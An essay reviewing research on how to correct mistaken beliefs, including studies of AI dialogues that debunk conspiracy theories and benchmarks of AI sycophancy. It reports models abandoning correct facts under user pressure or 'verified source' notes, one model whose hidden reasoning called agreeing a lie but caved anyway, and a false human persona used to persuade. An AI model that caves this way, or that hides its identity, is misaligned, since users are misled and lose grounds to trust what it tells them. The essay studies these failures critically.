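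These results support giving a few sentences of explanation, but they don't show whether a page would work better. The meta-analysis *Debunking* found that more detailed messages were associated with larger debunking effects, but also with more persistence of the falsehood. One possible reason is that researchers wrote longer corrections for falsehoods that were harder to dislodge, though that is a guess.

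*Debunking* also found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with reasons supporting the falsehood. It often helps to begin with one reason why the user's mistake is understandable, but a long list, even if meant politely, could amount to arguing for the falsehood just before correcting it.

### Giving an alternative explanation

The minibus experiment shows that a retraction can work much better when it includes an alternative. Among students who had read that the passengers were not elderly, 38% still chose "elderly" when asked the passengers' age. Among those who had also read that the passengers were schoolchildren, 7% did. The first group knew that "elderly" was wrong but had no other answer to give.

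Even the plain retraction removed most references to elderly passengers, whereas Johnson and Seifert's had hardly worked. The passengers' age was a side detail, while the paint and gas in the warehouse explained the fire. Kan and colleagues also scored leniently, because they didn't count an answer as relying on the falsehood if it mentioned both the elderly passengers and the children.

The laundromat fire was a harder test because the falsehood concerned the cause, and any answer that included it counted in the last column. Even when the correction named the clogged vents and blamed the electrical fault instead, 62% of answers included the vents. People who had never read about the vents chose them just as often, since clogged vents are a plausible cause of a laundromat fire. The correction had undone the effect of the story and left people with what they would have guessed anyway. The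 groups had only about 20 people each, but the result suggests that when a user's mistake is also the natural guess, an assistant has to undo the effect of what the user read and also offer an alternative convincing enough to replace the guess.

Research on conspiracy theories offers a broader comparison. In *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, Stasielowicz pooled 273 effects from 56 samples with 27,996 participants. The average effect was small, at g = 0.16 (g is nearly the same measure as d), and effects varied a great deal between studies. Messages that checked specific claims or offered alternative explanations did better than average, according to Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*. Ridicule and general lessons in scepticism did less well.

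Stasielowicz estimates that interventions following several recommendations at once could have effects larger than g = 0.3. One recommendation is to measure belief with more than one question, which helps a study detect change but doesn't make the message more persuasive. The results also come mostly from comparing different studies, so messages with alternative explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. Stasielowicz rated 82% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because it is hard to hide the purpose of a message that argues against a conspiracy theory.

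An earlier and smaller review, *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), was more favourable to training in critical thinking, though it judged most of the interventions in its 25 studies ineffective. An assistant correcting one mistaken premise can't realistically teach a course in critical thinking, so the newer evidence on specific claims is more useful to it.

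In *Do the protective effects last?*, Buczel, Siwiak and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding a warning makes an alternative explanation more effective, in two experiments with 441 participants in Poland. An alternative explanation reduced reliance on the falsehood. It worked even better at first if participants had already received a warning or an "inoculation", which warns people and shows them how misleading messages work. However, reliance on the falsehood rose again within a week.

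The content and timing of a warning both matter. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that explaining the continued influence effect to people in advance helped more than a general reminder that the media don't always check their facts. In *How do forewarnings and post-warnings affect misinformation reliance?* (2024), which had 337 participants, warnings helped only if people read them before the falsehood. An assistant usually learns of a mistaken belief after the user has acquired it, so it is too late to warn them. Adding "there is a lot of misinformation about this topic" to a correction is therefore unlikely to help much.

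No experiment described here tested a plain retraction, a refutation and an alternative explanation on the same falsehood. Kan and colleagues left out refutations, and Swire and colleagues deliberately left out alternatives. Adding either one worked better than a plain retraction, but these studies can't show which helps more. An assistant can usually offer both in two or three sentences.

### Ending on the fact and citing a source

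The advice to repeat the fact at the end has mostly indirect support. In Swire and colleagues' experiments, after a week people were better at remembering that true statements were true than that myths were false. That is a reason to give users a true statement and not just a denial. In a three-sentence reply, though, repeating the fact would be tedious, and stating it clearly once is probably enough.

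The evidence on the source of a correction is more mixed. Ecker and colleagues conclude that credible correctors do better, but that the credibility of whoever spread the falsehood may matter more. They add that people seem to care more about a corrector's trustworthiness than its expertise, except perhaps on scientific and medical questions. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, the corrector's credibility made a difference only to people the researchers had inoculated beforehand. In the waterworks experiment by Hey and colleagues, the corrector's credibility mattered only if readers knew the source in advance.

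An assistant can do little to change how much a user trusts AI, but it can cite a source the user is likely to trust, such as a national health service. If the waterworks result carries over, the source should come before or alongside the correction, because a link at the bottom of the page may come too late for the user to take it into account while reading. Assistants might not start at a great disadvantage, since Ecker and colleagues report that corrections by algorithms on social media can be effective, although those corrections were quite different from a reply to someone's own question.

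### Whether corrections backfire

People who worry that corrections will backfire are usually thinking of one of three mechanisms. The first is familiarity, because a correction has to mention the falsehood and people are more likely to believe claims they have met before. The second is worldview, meaning that people whose identity or values are tied to a falsehood defend it more strongly when someone challenges it. The third is too many arguments, which might make a correction so tiring or suspicious that readers fall back on the simpler falsehood.

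Much of the worry about familiarity comes from an unpublished study. As Swire and colleagues describe it, people who read a leaflet of myths and facts about the flu vaccine could tell the myths from the facts straight afterwards. Half an hour later they took 15% of the myths for facts, and they had a less favourable attitude to the vaccine than people who had not seen the leaflet. But no results are available on whether the leaflet's readers believed the myths more than the others did. The topic was also contentious, so their attitudes may have hardened for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

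Researchers have since tried hard to produce the backfire effect. Swire and colleagues repeated the myths, included older adults and waited up to three weeks, yet average belief in the myths stayed below its starting point. In the student experiment, only one myth, that cancer screening is greatly beneficial, was rated higher a week after the correction than before it (5.33 against 5.04), and only when the correction was a plain retraction. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* also found no backfire, though it repeated an earlier study that had reported one and added a bare list of myths marked as false, the format that should have been most likely to cause it.

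A correction could be more likely to backfire when people first hear of the falsehood from it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found a small backfire of this kind in its first experiment, and the researchers then tried to replicate it. Across all the experiments, people who saw only the correction generally believed the falsehood no more than people who had seen nothing, according to Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*.

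The worldview backfire effect became famous through *When Corrections Fail*, a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Its best-known experiment tested a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe the claim than conservatives who didn't. The finding caused alarm because it implied that correcting fake news could be worse than doing nothing, as Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) explains.

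Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for the effect on a wide variety of political issues in experiments published in 2019. Participants read false claims by American politicians, some followed by a correction based on data from a neutral government source. None of the experiments produced a backfire, even when the politician was on the participants' own side, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *the elusive backfire effect*. Nyhan later argued, in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), that researchers and journalists had exaggerated how general the original finding was, and that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

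Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that, as far as they know, every worldview backfire has appeared in a subgroup of a study's participants, and that the subgroups differ from study to study. A researcher who examines enough subgroups will sometimes find one whose beliefs moved away from the correction by chance.

They also give a reason why chance plays such a large part. Suppose someone's belief in a claim stays at 5 out of 10, but their answer varies between 4 and 6 from day to day. If they answer 4 before a correction and 6 afterwards, the correction seems to have strengthened their belief. This happens more often when the question is less reliable. In an earlier meta-analysis of 72 measures, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that single-question measures made up half of the total but accounted for 81% of the reported backfires.

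Two experiments tested the idea directly by asking 388 and 532 Americans, respectively, to rate 21 false claims twice, three weeks apart. About half the participants in each experiment read corrections after the first rating. No claim showed more backfires among people who read the corrections than among those who didn't. Apparent backfires were more common for claims with less reliable ratings, and the correlations between reliability and backfires were −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. Backfires had no detectable connection with how important people thought a claim was or how strongly they had believed it, which is hard to reconcile with the worldview explanation. Newer and less familiar claims showed more backfires, but familiarity did not consistently add to what reliability already explained.

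This explains well why backfires appear and then fail to replicate, but it doesn't rule out real ones. Random error should raise ratings about as often in a control group as in a corrected group, so it can't account for a backfire that turns up repeatedly against a randomised control. Hardly any backfires have done that so far. However, Swire-Thompson and colleagues recruited ordinary online participants, not committed conspiracy theorists, and Stasielowicz told Dolan that some interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy thinking. Many of the studies in that meta-analysis were small, so some of those cases, though perhaps not all, are probably noise.

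**Too many arguments.** There is less evidence on this version, but the existing evidence counts against it. In Swire and colleagues' experiments, explanations of several sentences reduced belief more than bare denials did. Those experiments did not test explanations ten times as long, which an assistant can easily write. A better reason for an assistant to be brief is that a long reply can hide the correction, as some of GPT-5's responses did in *MedRedFlag*.

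The risk of backfire therefore gives an assistant little reason to withhold a correction or avoid naming the falsehood. The familiarity fear does justify mentioning a falsehood only as often as necessary and not bringing up myths the user hasn't raised. The worldview fear should affect tone, because a correction that mocks the user or their political side gives them a reason to dismiss it that is unrelated to the evidence. The risk that a correction is too vague to show what was wrong is better documented than the risk that it backfires.

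### An example: antibiotics for flu

Suppose a user says they have flu and asks which antibiotic will clear it fastest. The mistaken premise is that antibiotics work against flu. A weak reply might read:

> Azithromycin has one of the shortest courses, often only three to five days. Antibiotics aren't always effective against flu, so check with your doctor first.

Both sentences are true in a narrow sense, but together they mislead. The first answers the question as asked, so it seems to confirm the premise, and a user may well assume a short course means a fast cure. The second implies that antibiotics sometimes clear flu. It also reads like a routine disclaimer and comes after the name of a drug.

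A plain retraction is much better:

> Antibiotics don't work against flu.

This names the falsehood and leaves no doubt that it is false. But the user wanted to get better quickly and still doesn't know how. If they once took antibiotics for flu and recovered, the reply also gives them no reason to trust it over their own experience. A full correction deals with both problems:

> Antivirals such as oseltamivir (Tamiflu) can shorten flu. Antibiotics, including any you have left over at home, won't clear it, because they only work on bacteria and flu is a virus. If you've felt better after taking them for flu before, you were probably recovering anyway, as most people do within about a week. Antivirals usually shorten flu by about a day and work best if you start within two days of your first symptoms. If you want to try one, it's best to call a doctor or pharmacist today, especially if you're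 over 65, pregnant, or have a condition such as asthma or diabetes. You need urgent help if you have trouble breathing or chest pain, or if you start to improve and then get worse. Those can be signs of pneumonia, which may need antibiotics, but the medicine to ask about for the flu itself is an antiviral.

The first sentence states the fact, names the falsehood, and answers the user's underlying question of how to recover sooner. The second explains why antibiotics don't work. The reply then fills two gaps that the plain retraction left. It offers antivirals as something to take instead, and it explains that the user got better last time through natural recovery. The experiments on alternative explanations mostly concern the second kind of gap, a missing cause. It is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that people also need a new plan when a correction rules out their old one.

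The remark about leftover antibiotics addresses a conclusion the user may have already drawn from the false premise. Van Huijstee and colleagues found with the fictional fraud that correcting a claim does not automatically correct what people have inferred from it. The reply also doesn't call the belief a common myth or explain at length why people hold it, since neither would help someone who is ill.

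The answer is around 160 words long, more than twice the length of the corrections Swire-Thompson and colleagues used, which averaged 60. Less than half of it corrects the user's mistake, and the rest is practical help. Most of that help could be cut if the question were less urgent. The part about pneumonia has to stay here, because a user who learned only that antibiotics are useless for their illness might later refuse them when they were needed. It also allows for a second possible mistake, since the user may not have flu.

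## Correcting a committed belief in conversation

Some false beliefs survive a well-worded correction because people have reasons for them that the correction doesn't address. Someone may think NASA faked the Moon landings because the flag seems to wave, because the photographs show no stars, or because of the radiation on the way. A paragraph about radiation won't help someone whose reason is the flag. In a conversation, an assistant can find out which reason matters to the person and respond to it. If it's the flag, the assistant can explain that a horizontal rod held it out, and that it kept swinging after the astronauts let go because there was no air to slow it down.

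Research on AI dialogues of this kind largely follows *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Conspiracy theories were thought to resist evidence because they satisfy psychological needs. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had been too weak and too general. They had some reason to suspect this, because about half the interventions covered by *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* were priming tasks, such as exercises that encourage analytical thinking, which don't address any particular theory.

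Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) describes a study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Some discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, while others chatted with the model about a neutral topic. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. On a 100-point scale, a 20% drop would take someone from 80 to 64, leaving them less sure but still a believer.

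### How the dialogue works

Participants first described, in their own words, a theory they believed and their evidence for it. The model summarised the belief, and participants rated how strongly they believed the summary.

An assistant has good reasons to copy both steps. People who believe the same theory often believe it for different reasons. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, recorded the claims of 112 people who discussed the "Great Replacement", the false theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians. Of the claims supporting the theory, 60% came from only one person each, so a standard rebuttal would have missed most of them. A summary also lets users say if the assistant has misunderstood them. In a similar experiment, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language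 models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, excluded 105 people who rated the model's summary of their belief as inaccurate. Without that check, the model would have argued against a belief they didn't hold.

One of the 2024 dialogues, which Nieman Lab reprints, shows the remaining steps. The participant believed that aliens had appeared at a Miami shopping mall and rated this belief 78 out of 100. The news had reported a fight among teenagers, but the participant asked why every police officer in the city would turn up for that, and mentioned a video of what looked like an alien.

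The model first acknowledged that the size of the police response was puzzling. It then answered each reason separately, saying that police often arrive in force before they know how serious a situation is and that the video might show someone in a costume. It finished by asking what the participant thought.

The participant wasn't convinced, and asked why the place had been so brightly lit and why nobody had been arrested. Neither objection had appeared in the first message, so a single reply could hardly have anticipated them. The model replied that police use bright lights to see what is going on, and that the figure in the photograph might have been someone they questioned and released. It suggested that the simplest alternative explanation was that the incident had been misreported or exaggerated. The participant agreed, and the rating fell to 12.

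This was several times the average change, though the model gave surprisingly little evidence. It listed many things that could have happened at the mall but hardly anything that did. It also referred to "the fact that no arrests were made" without checking whether this was true, so it may have accepted one mistaken premise while correcting another. An assistant that can search the web should look up what the police and witnesses reported.

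### What makes it work

The conversations combine politeness, attention, an apparently impartial partner and a lot of information, any of which could have changed people's minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate these in a follow-up, *Just the facts*, with 1,297 people and eight versions of the dialogue. The effect remained in most versions but disappeared when the model gave no factual counterevidence. This is strong evidence that the facts are necessary, though the Miami dialogue suggests that participants may be lenient about what they accept as fact.

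Politeness seems to matter less. Rand told Nieman Lab that the dialogue worked just as well when the researchers told the model to stop building rapport and only present the facts, though he expected outright rudeness to work less well. An assistant can therefore use one sentence to acknowledge what is right in the user's reasoning, such as "It's true that the flag moves in the footage." This is more useful than praising the question.

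Dialogue also did better than general information in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats believed the attempt was fake, and some Republicans believed it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation reduced such beliefs (d = 0.38) compared with a control group whose members either read a fact sheet about the attack or discussed an unrelated topic with a model. Because a fact sheet can't address each reader's own reasons, the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the exchange itself and how much from tailoring the evidence. If a user has already explained why they believe something, one specific reply may achieve much of what a longer conversation would.

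Researchers disagree about whether it matters that the conversation partner is an AI. Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". GPT-4o always argued against the participant's belief for two rounds. Neither the label nor a more human style of conversation made a detectable difference. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and confidence in other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5. Everyone discussed their own belief, so there was no control group to show how much confidence would have fallen anyway. This weakens the estimate of the total effect but not the comparison between labels.

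Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, 2026) got a different result with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They falsely told some participants that their chat partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theories fell by about 14 points among these participants and about 8 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI. Participants who thought their partner was human also saw it as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of AI, especially when their health is at stake.

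Their analysis may exaggerate the difference because it left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. People who found the arguments unconvincing may have been more likely to have this doubt, and leaving them out would make the human label look more effective. The excluded people started with similar levels of belief, but they may still have responded differently to the conversation. In both experiments, people who knew they were talking to an AI still became less confident in their false beliefs, so an assistant doesn't need to pass for a person.

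### When identity or politics is involved

Many of the theories in the 2024 study probably mattered little to participants' lives. Ballot and colleagues point out that the most common topic was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which happened over sixty years ago. In January 2025, Rabb and colleagues tested a harder case with 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. One group discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. A second group discussed working from home, and a third only read that people had identified their belief as a dangerous conspiracy theory.

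The debunking dialogue reduced confidence by 13 points more than the unrelated conversation and 9 points more than the label. The 13-point difference is close to the 16.8 and 12.3 points that Costello and colleagues found in their two main studies. The 9-point difference helps address a common worry that participants in such experiments report what they think the researchers want to hear, because the label made the researchers' view obvious but had much less effect. Still, several rounds of argument probably put more pressure on people to concede than one sentence does, so some of the 9 points could be politeness.

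The dialogue worked somewhat less well on people who believed most strongly in antisemitic conspiracy theories overall. About a month later, 896 participants answered again. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82 before the dialogue to 67 just after it, then risen to 70. But Rabb and colleagues estimate that only 49% of the original effect remained, largely because belief in the control group had also fallen in the meantime.

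They also asked participants how favourably they viewed Jews. The dialogue made no difference on average, but among the 266 people who had started with an unfavourable view, it raised ratings by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the control group. Van Huijstee and colleagues had found that correcting a belief often leaves related judgments in place. In this study, at least some related judgments changed too, perhaps because participants had stated their own reasons and the model could answer them.

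People may resist a correction because they distrust the corrector rather than because they are attached to the belief. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of such distrust in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they published their plan before collecting the data. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1 about an economic claim that they believed but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read a general warning that AI can be biased. Others read that the model's training data was slanted against their own party. The strongest warning added real details about the political donations or statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a real photograph of him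 with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever politician the participant was more likely to oppose.

Agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 with no warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% smaller drop (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had agreed strongly with the claim, 34% completely reversed their view with no warning, compared with 22% with the strongest warning. The general warning made no detectable difference, so an assistant can probably admit that it makes mistakes without losing much of its ability to correct people.

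The 28% may be an underestimate. Every participant had a corrective conversation, so nobody knows how far agreement would have fallen without one. People chosen for agreeing with a claim often agree a little less when asked again. If that effect accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the conversation accounted for 1.0 point, and the warning removed about a third of that.

People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more rather than withdrawing from the conversation, judging by an AI model's comparisons of the transcripts. This is better for an assistant than silence, because it can answer an objection. When a user suspects political bias, it makes sense to cite sources that the user's side trusts and to concede points where the evidence is mixed, though DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test either remedy.

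### How much carries over to ordinary assistants

Unlike the models in these experiments, an ordinary assistant usually has no instructions to change people's minds, and it may lean towards agreement. Hall and Hart (2026) asked 438 people to choose a relationship problem they cared about and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default settings. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that people liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in greater depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

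Relationship problems rarely have a correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that people dislike having their facts corrected. It also measured how much people engaged and felt they had learned, not whether they made better decisions. But other research supports the same conclusion. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), people who got agreeable advice about personal conflicts became more convinced they were right, and still preferred the agreeable AI. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports similar problems with political topics in three experiments with 3,285 people.

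These preferences can shape the models, because developers train them partly on which replies people like. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. As Lee recounts, the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Longer use may add to the problem. Researchers at Penn State and MIT followed 38 people using a chatbot in daily life for two weeks and found that the details a chatbot stores about a user can make it more likely to agree with them and less likely to correct them.

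A developer can counteract this tendency fairly easily. Lee describes a study in which Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusions. When instructed not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user, the models gave 74% fewer replies that affirmed a delusion. Simulated users can't show whether real ones would tolerate this, but people may want more disagreement than their ratings suggest. *Designed to Agree* cites a study whose respondents said they would like chatbots to challenge and correct them more.

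Ordinary users also haven't agreed to a debate. The study participants had signed up and had a reason to finish, yet more than 40% of those in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues dropped out. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a speech about the Moon landings may not want a three-round debate about whether they happened. The assistant can correct the claim briefly and offer to go through the evidence. A full dialogue is more appropriate when the user has brought up the belief to discuss it or is about to act on it in a way that could cause serious harm.

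Another limitation is that all these experiments mainly measured how strongly participants said they believed a claim. Johnson and Seifert's warehouse experiments showed that direct questions can miss much of a falsehood's influence, and ratings after a debunking dialogue may have the same weakness. Costello and colleagues found some evidence of wider change, since conversations about one conspiracy theory also reduced belief in unrelated ones and changed people's intentions, but the intentions were self-reported too. A better test would be to ask participants to explain a new event and count how often they use the old theory.

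### Where correcting becomes manipulating

Language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, as another team led by Costello showed in 2026. Changing a user's mind is therefore no evidence that the assistant was right, and developers who train assistants to be persuasive will also make their mistaken corrections more persuasive.

Users may not provide much protection against this. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), 3,132 people across five experiments faced difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes only partly helped. A user who had sensibly been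 unsure could easily come away from a mistaken correction feeling certain.

Accuracy isn't enough to make a correction legitimate, though. In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, the false human label nearly doubled the effect of the dialogue, and the theories it helped to correct were unfounded. An assistant that told users it was a journalist would still be manipulating them, because the lie only makes them trust the speaker and gives them no reason to think the theory is false.

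One useful test is whether the user would have grounds to object if they knew exactly how the assistant had tried to change their mind. They clearly would if the assistant had posed as a journalist, but probably wouldn't if it had looked for the evidence most relevant to their own doubts. Being open about the aim also seems to make little difference to how well the correction works. Rand told Nieman Lab that the dialogue worked just as well when researchers told participants in advance that the AI would try to talk them out of their belief.

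Disclosure can make a method less effective even when the method isn't manipulative. The partisan warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment made the conversations less effective, but they only gave participants a reason to doubt the source and didn't reveal any trick in the arguments. People may reasonably want stronger evidence from a source they think is biased. An assistant shouldn't hide facts about its maker to avoid that reaction.

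Selective evidence is a harder case. The prompt in DiGiuseppe and Robison's preprint told the model to "strategically select your arguments, tone, and style to maximize persuasiveness", and not to fabricate evidence. A model can obey both instructions and still leave out the best evidence on the other side. Every explanation leaves something out, and an assistant that ignored whether its wording was persuasive would correct hardly anyone. An omission becomes manipulative when the missing evidence would change how confident a reasonable user should be. If economists disagree about how much rent control reduces the supply of housing, for example, the assistant should say so even if this makes its case less persuasive.

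The same experiment shows how easily a correction can become political. One of its six "misconceptions" was that the federal government should cut spending in hard times, as a household must. The comparison rests partly on factual claims that an assistant can correct, such as the idea that a government has no more ways to raise money than a family does. But whether the government should cut spending also depends on what people want it to do. The researchers asked the model to work out what economists agreed on and persuade participants of it. An assistant without such instructions can explain where the comparison fails and leave the decision about spending to the user.

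## Responding when the user disputes the correction

Unlike the models in the debunking experiments, an ordinary assistant may retract a correction as soon as the user replies "No, that's wrong". Researchers call such an objection pushback, whether or not it comes with new evidence. If the assistant retracts the correction, the user keeps the false belief and gains what looks like confirmation of it.

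### How often models give way

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on how reliably language models answer questions about the climate. In one experiment, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and then by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model backed down, and some endorsed false claims, for example that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

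About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. This figure covers only answers that changed, though some of the lead author's remarks to UN News could give the impression that the models dropped eight in ten of their correct answers. If abandoned answers account for the whole fall in accuracy, roughly 25 to 28 points of it came before the researchers offered any evidence, real or fake. The report names only two of the 15 models and gives no separate results for any of them, as Illingworth (2026) points out in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, so it can't show whether some models did much better than others.

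Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona used a different method and found far lower rates, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a row to seven models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the falsehoods in 0.08% of its replies, the lowest rate, and ChatGPT 3.5 in 12.3%, the highest. ChatGPT 3.5 accepted 3 of the 100 statements the first time and 18 by the fiftieth, and in some conversations it alternated between agreeing and disagreeing. All seven models are now old. The test was also easier than the UNESCO one in that most of the statements inverted well-known facts and the user only repeated them, without inventing evidence.

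*SPINE* (Tang, Wei et al., 2026) found that models abandon corrections more often when users argue longer and in more varied ways. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who never gives up a false belief. Each conversation opened with a question from CREPE, a collection of Reddit questions with mistaken premises. After every reply, the simulated user picked one of 24 tactics, such as an appeal to common knowledge, and wrote a new challenge. The conversation ended when the tested model asserted the falsehood as a general truth, or after 25 turns. The table shows the share of 100 questions on which each model had failed by a given turn, including failures in its first reply.

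| Model | Wrong in first reply | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% |

Excluding the questions a model got wrong at the start barely changes the results. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave in on 64% of the rest, and Gemini on 97%. However, few people would argue about one fact for 25 turns, and the simulated user was instructed not to be persuaded however good the replies were. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own, and its verdicts matched a human's on 86% of a sample. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the rise from turn 5 to turn 25 is too large to be explained by judging errors.

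Short, scripted tests miss much of this. *SPINE* builds on SYCON-Bench, a benchmark of five-turn dialogues published in 2025. DeepSeek failed on 20% of the questions within five turns when it faced SYCON-Bench's fixed challenges, compared with 50% when the simulated user could respond to DeepSeek's replies.

In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors in the road detect metal, and held out for several turns before giving in at turn 12. In its reasoning, which the user wouldn't see, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of the reply. In many failures, the model had apparently not been persuaded that its answer was wrong. The correct fact was still in the reasoning in 83% of the failures by DeepSeek and Gemini, and in half of the failures by Claude Sonnet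 5 that had readable reasoning.

The kind of pressure mattered too. The models' position weakened after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 20% of faulty logical arguments and 22% of plain disagreements. However, the simulated user chose when to use each tactic, and may have turned to emotional appeals after other arguments had already weakened the model's position.

Studies seem to disagree about when models give way, but their findings can both be true, since many answers may change at the first objection and many of the rest later. In the UNESCO experiment, most concessions came at once. In *SPINE*, many failures came late, and *FIGS* (2026), another benchmark, places only 6% of sycophancy failures in the assistant's first reply and well over half in the last two of five. But the first reply in *FIGS* comes before any pressure has built up, and a model that has conceded can fail again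 in every later reply, whereas the UNESCO figure counts only the moment an answer changed. The UNESCO researchers also stopped after three kinds of challenge.

Results for the newest models are few and informal. In TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), the presenter Mikah Sargent tried three times to get GPT-6 to accept that Sydney is the capital of Australia, either by stating the claim or by doubting the model's answer, then did the same with the claim that 51 is prime. GPT-6 accepted neither claim. Illingworth tested three false climate claims on Claude, Gemini and the free version of ChatGPT in 27 conversations. Claude and Gemini kept saying the claims were false, but ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, mostly after the user claimed to be a climate scientist.

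ChatGPT's lapse is easy to overlook because a reply can drop a correction without endorsing the falsehood. Tang and colleagues call this a "soft cave" and don't count it as a failure in the figures above. Sargent saw something similar when he asked GPT-6 which of two friends was more in the wrong. It weakened its firm verdict to "only slightly" after two objections that added nothing about what had happened.

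Models differ so much in how often they give in to user pressure that giving in can't be an unavoidable feature of the technology. In *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025), repeated misleading prompts on multiple-choice science questions misled Llama 3 70B in 449 of 1,093 attempts, but OpenAI's o3 in only 4 of 1,148. Tang and colleagues also found that all four commercial models resisted better when the user pressed a stereotype instead of a factual error. They suggest this is because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't similarly train them to hold on to a fact.

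### When the objection cites an authority

A user may also object by citing a source. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested whether models defer to sources the way they defer to users. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a note endorsing a wrong answer. In one version, the note attributed the answer to "the verified source". In another, the user claimed to be an expert who was pretty sure of the answer.

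The verified-source note overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models, although it gave no evidence beyond the word "verified". In most of the models, it did more harm than the user's claim of expertise. More authoritative wording changed more answers, and hedged suggestions changed the fewest.

Kumar and Chopra then examined activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, in several open models. They identified one pattern associated with endorsement by a source and another with endorsement by a user, and removed each in turn. In three models, removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user pattern cut it by at most 11. Training a model to resist users' false claims may therefore leave it just as likely to accept false claims from a page with a self-applied "verified" label.

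Neither note made the eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, more likely to answer wrongly, but the same model gave way on nearly every question in *SPINE*. Evidently, we can't infer much about whether a model will resist a long argument from its resistance to a single misleading sentence.

### Refusing a valid objection

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on most of these tests, because the simulated users were always wrong. But it would be a bad assistant, because users are often right and some of an assistant's corrections target statements that were already correct.

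Researchers have studied this opposite failure much less. One team asked five leading models about nonexistent scenes in films and novels. When challenged with facts, a model might still insist that its invented scene was real, according to QOSHE's *You can persuade AI models to accept falsehoods as truth, study shows* (2026). The models could also be too compliant. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that a follow-up nudge raised agreement with a false claim by 28 percent. A model can resist facts and still yield to insistence, so it would be a mistake to class some models as stubborn and others as pliable.

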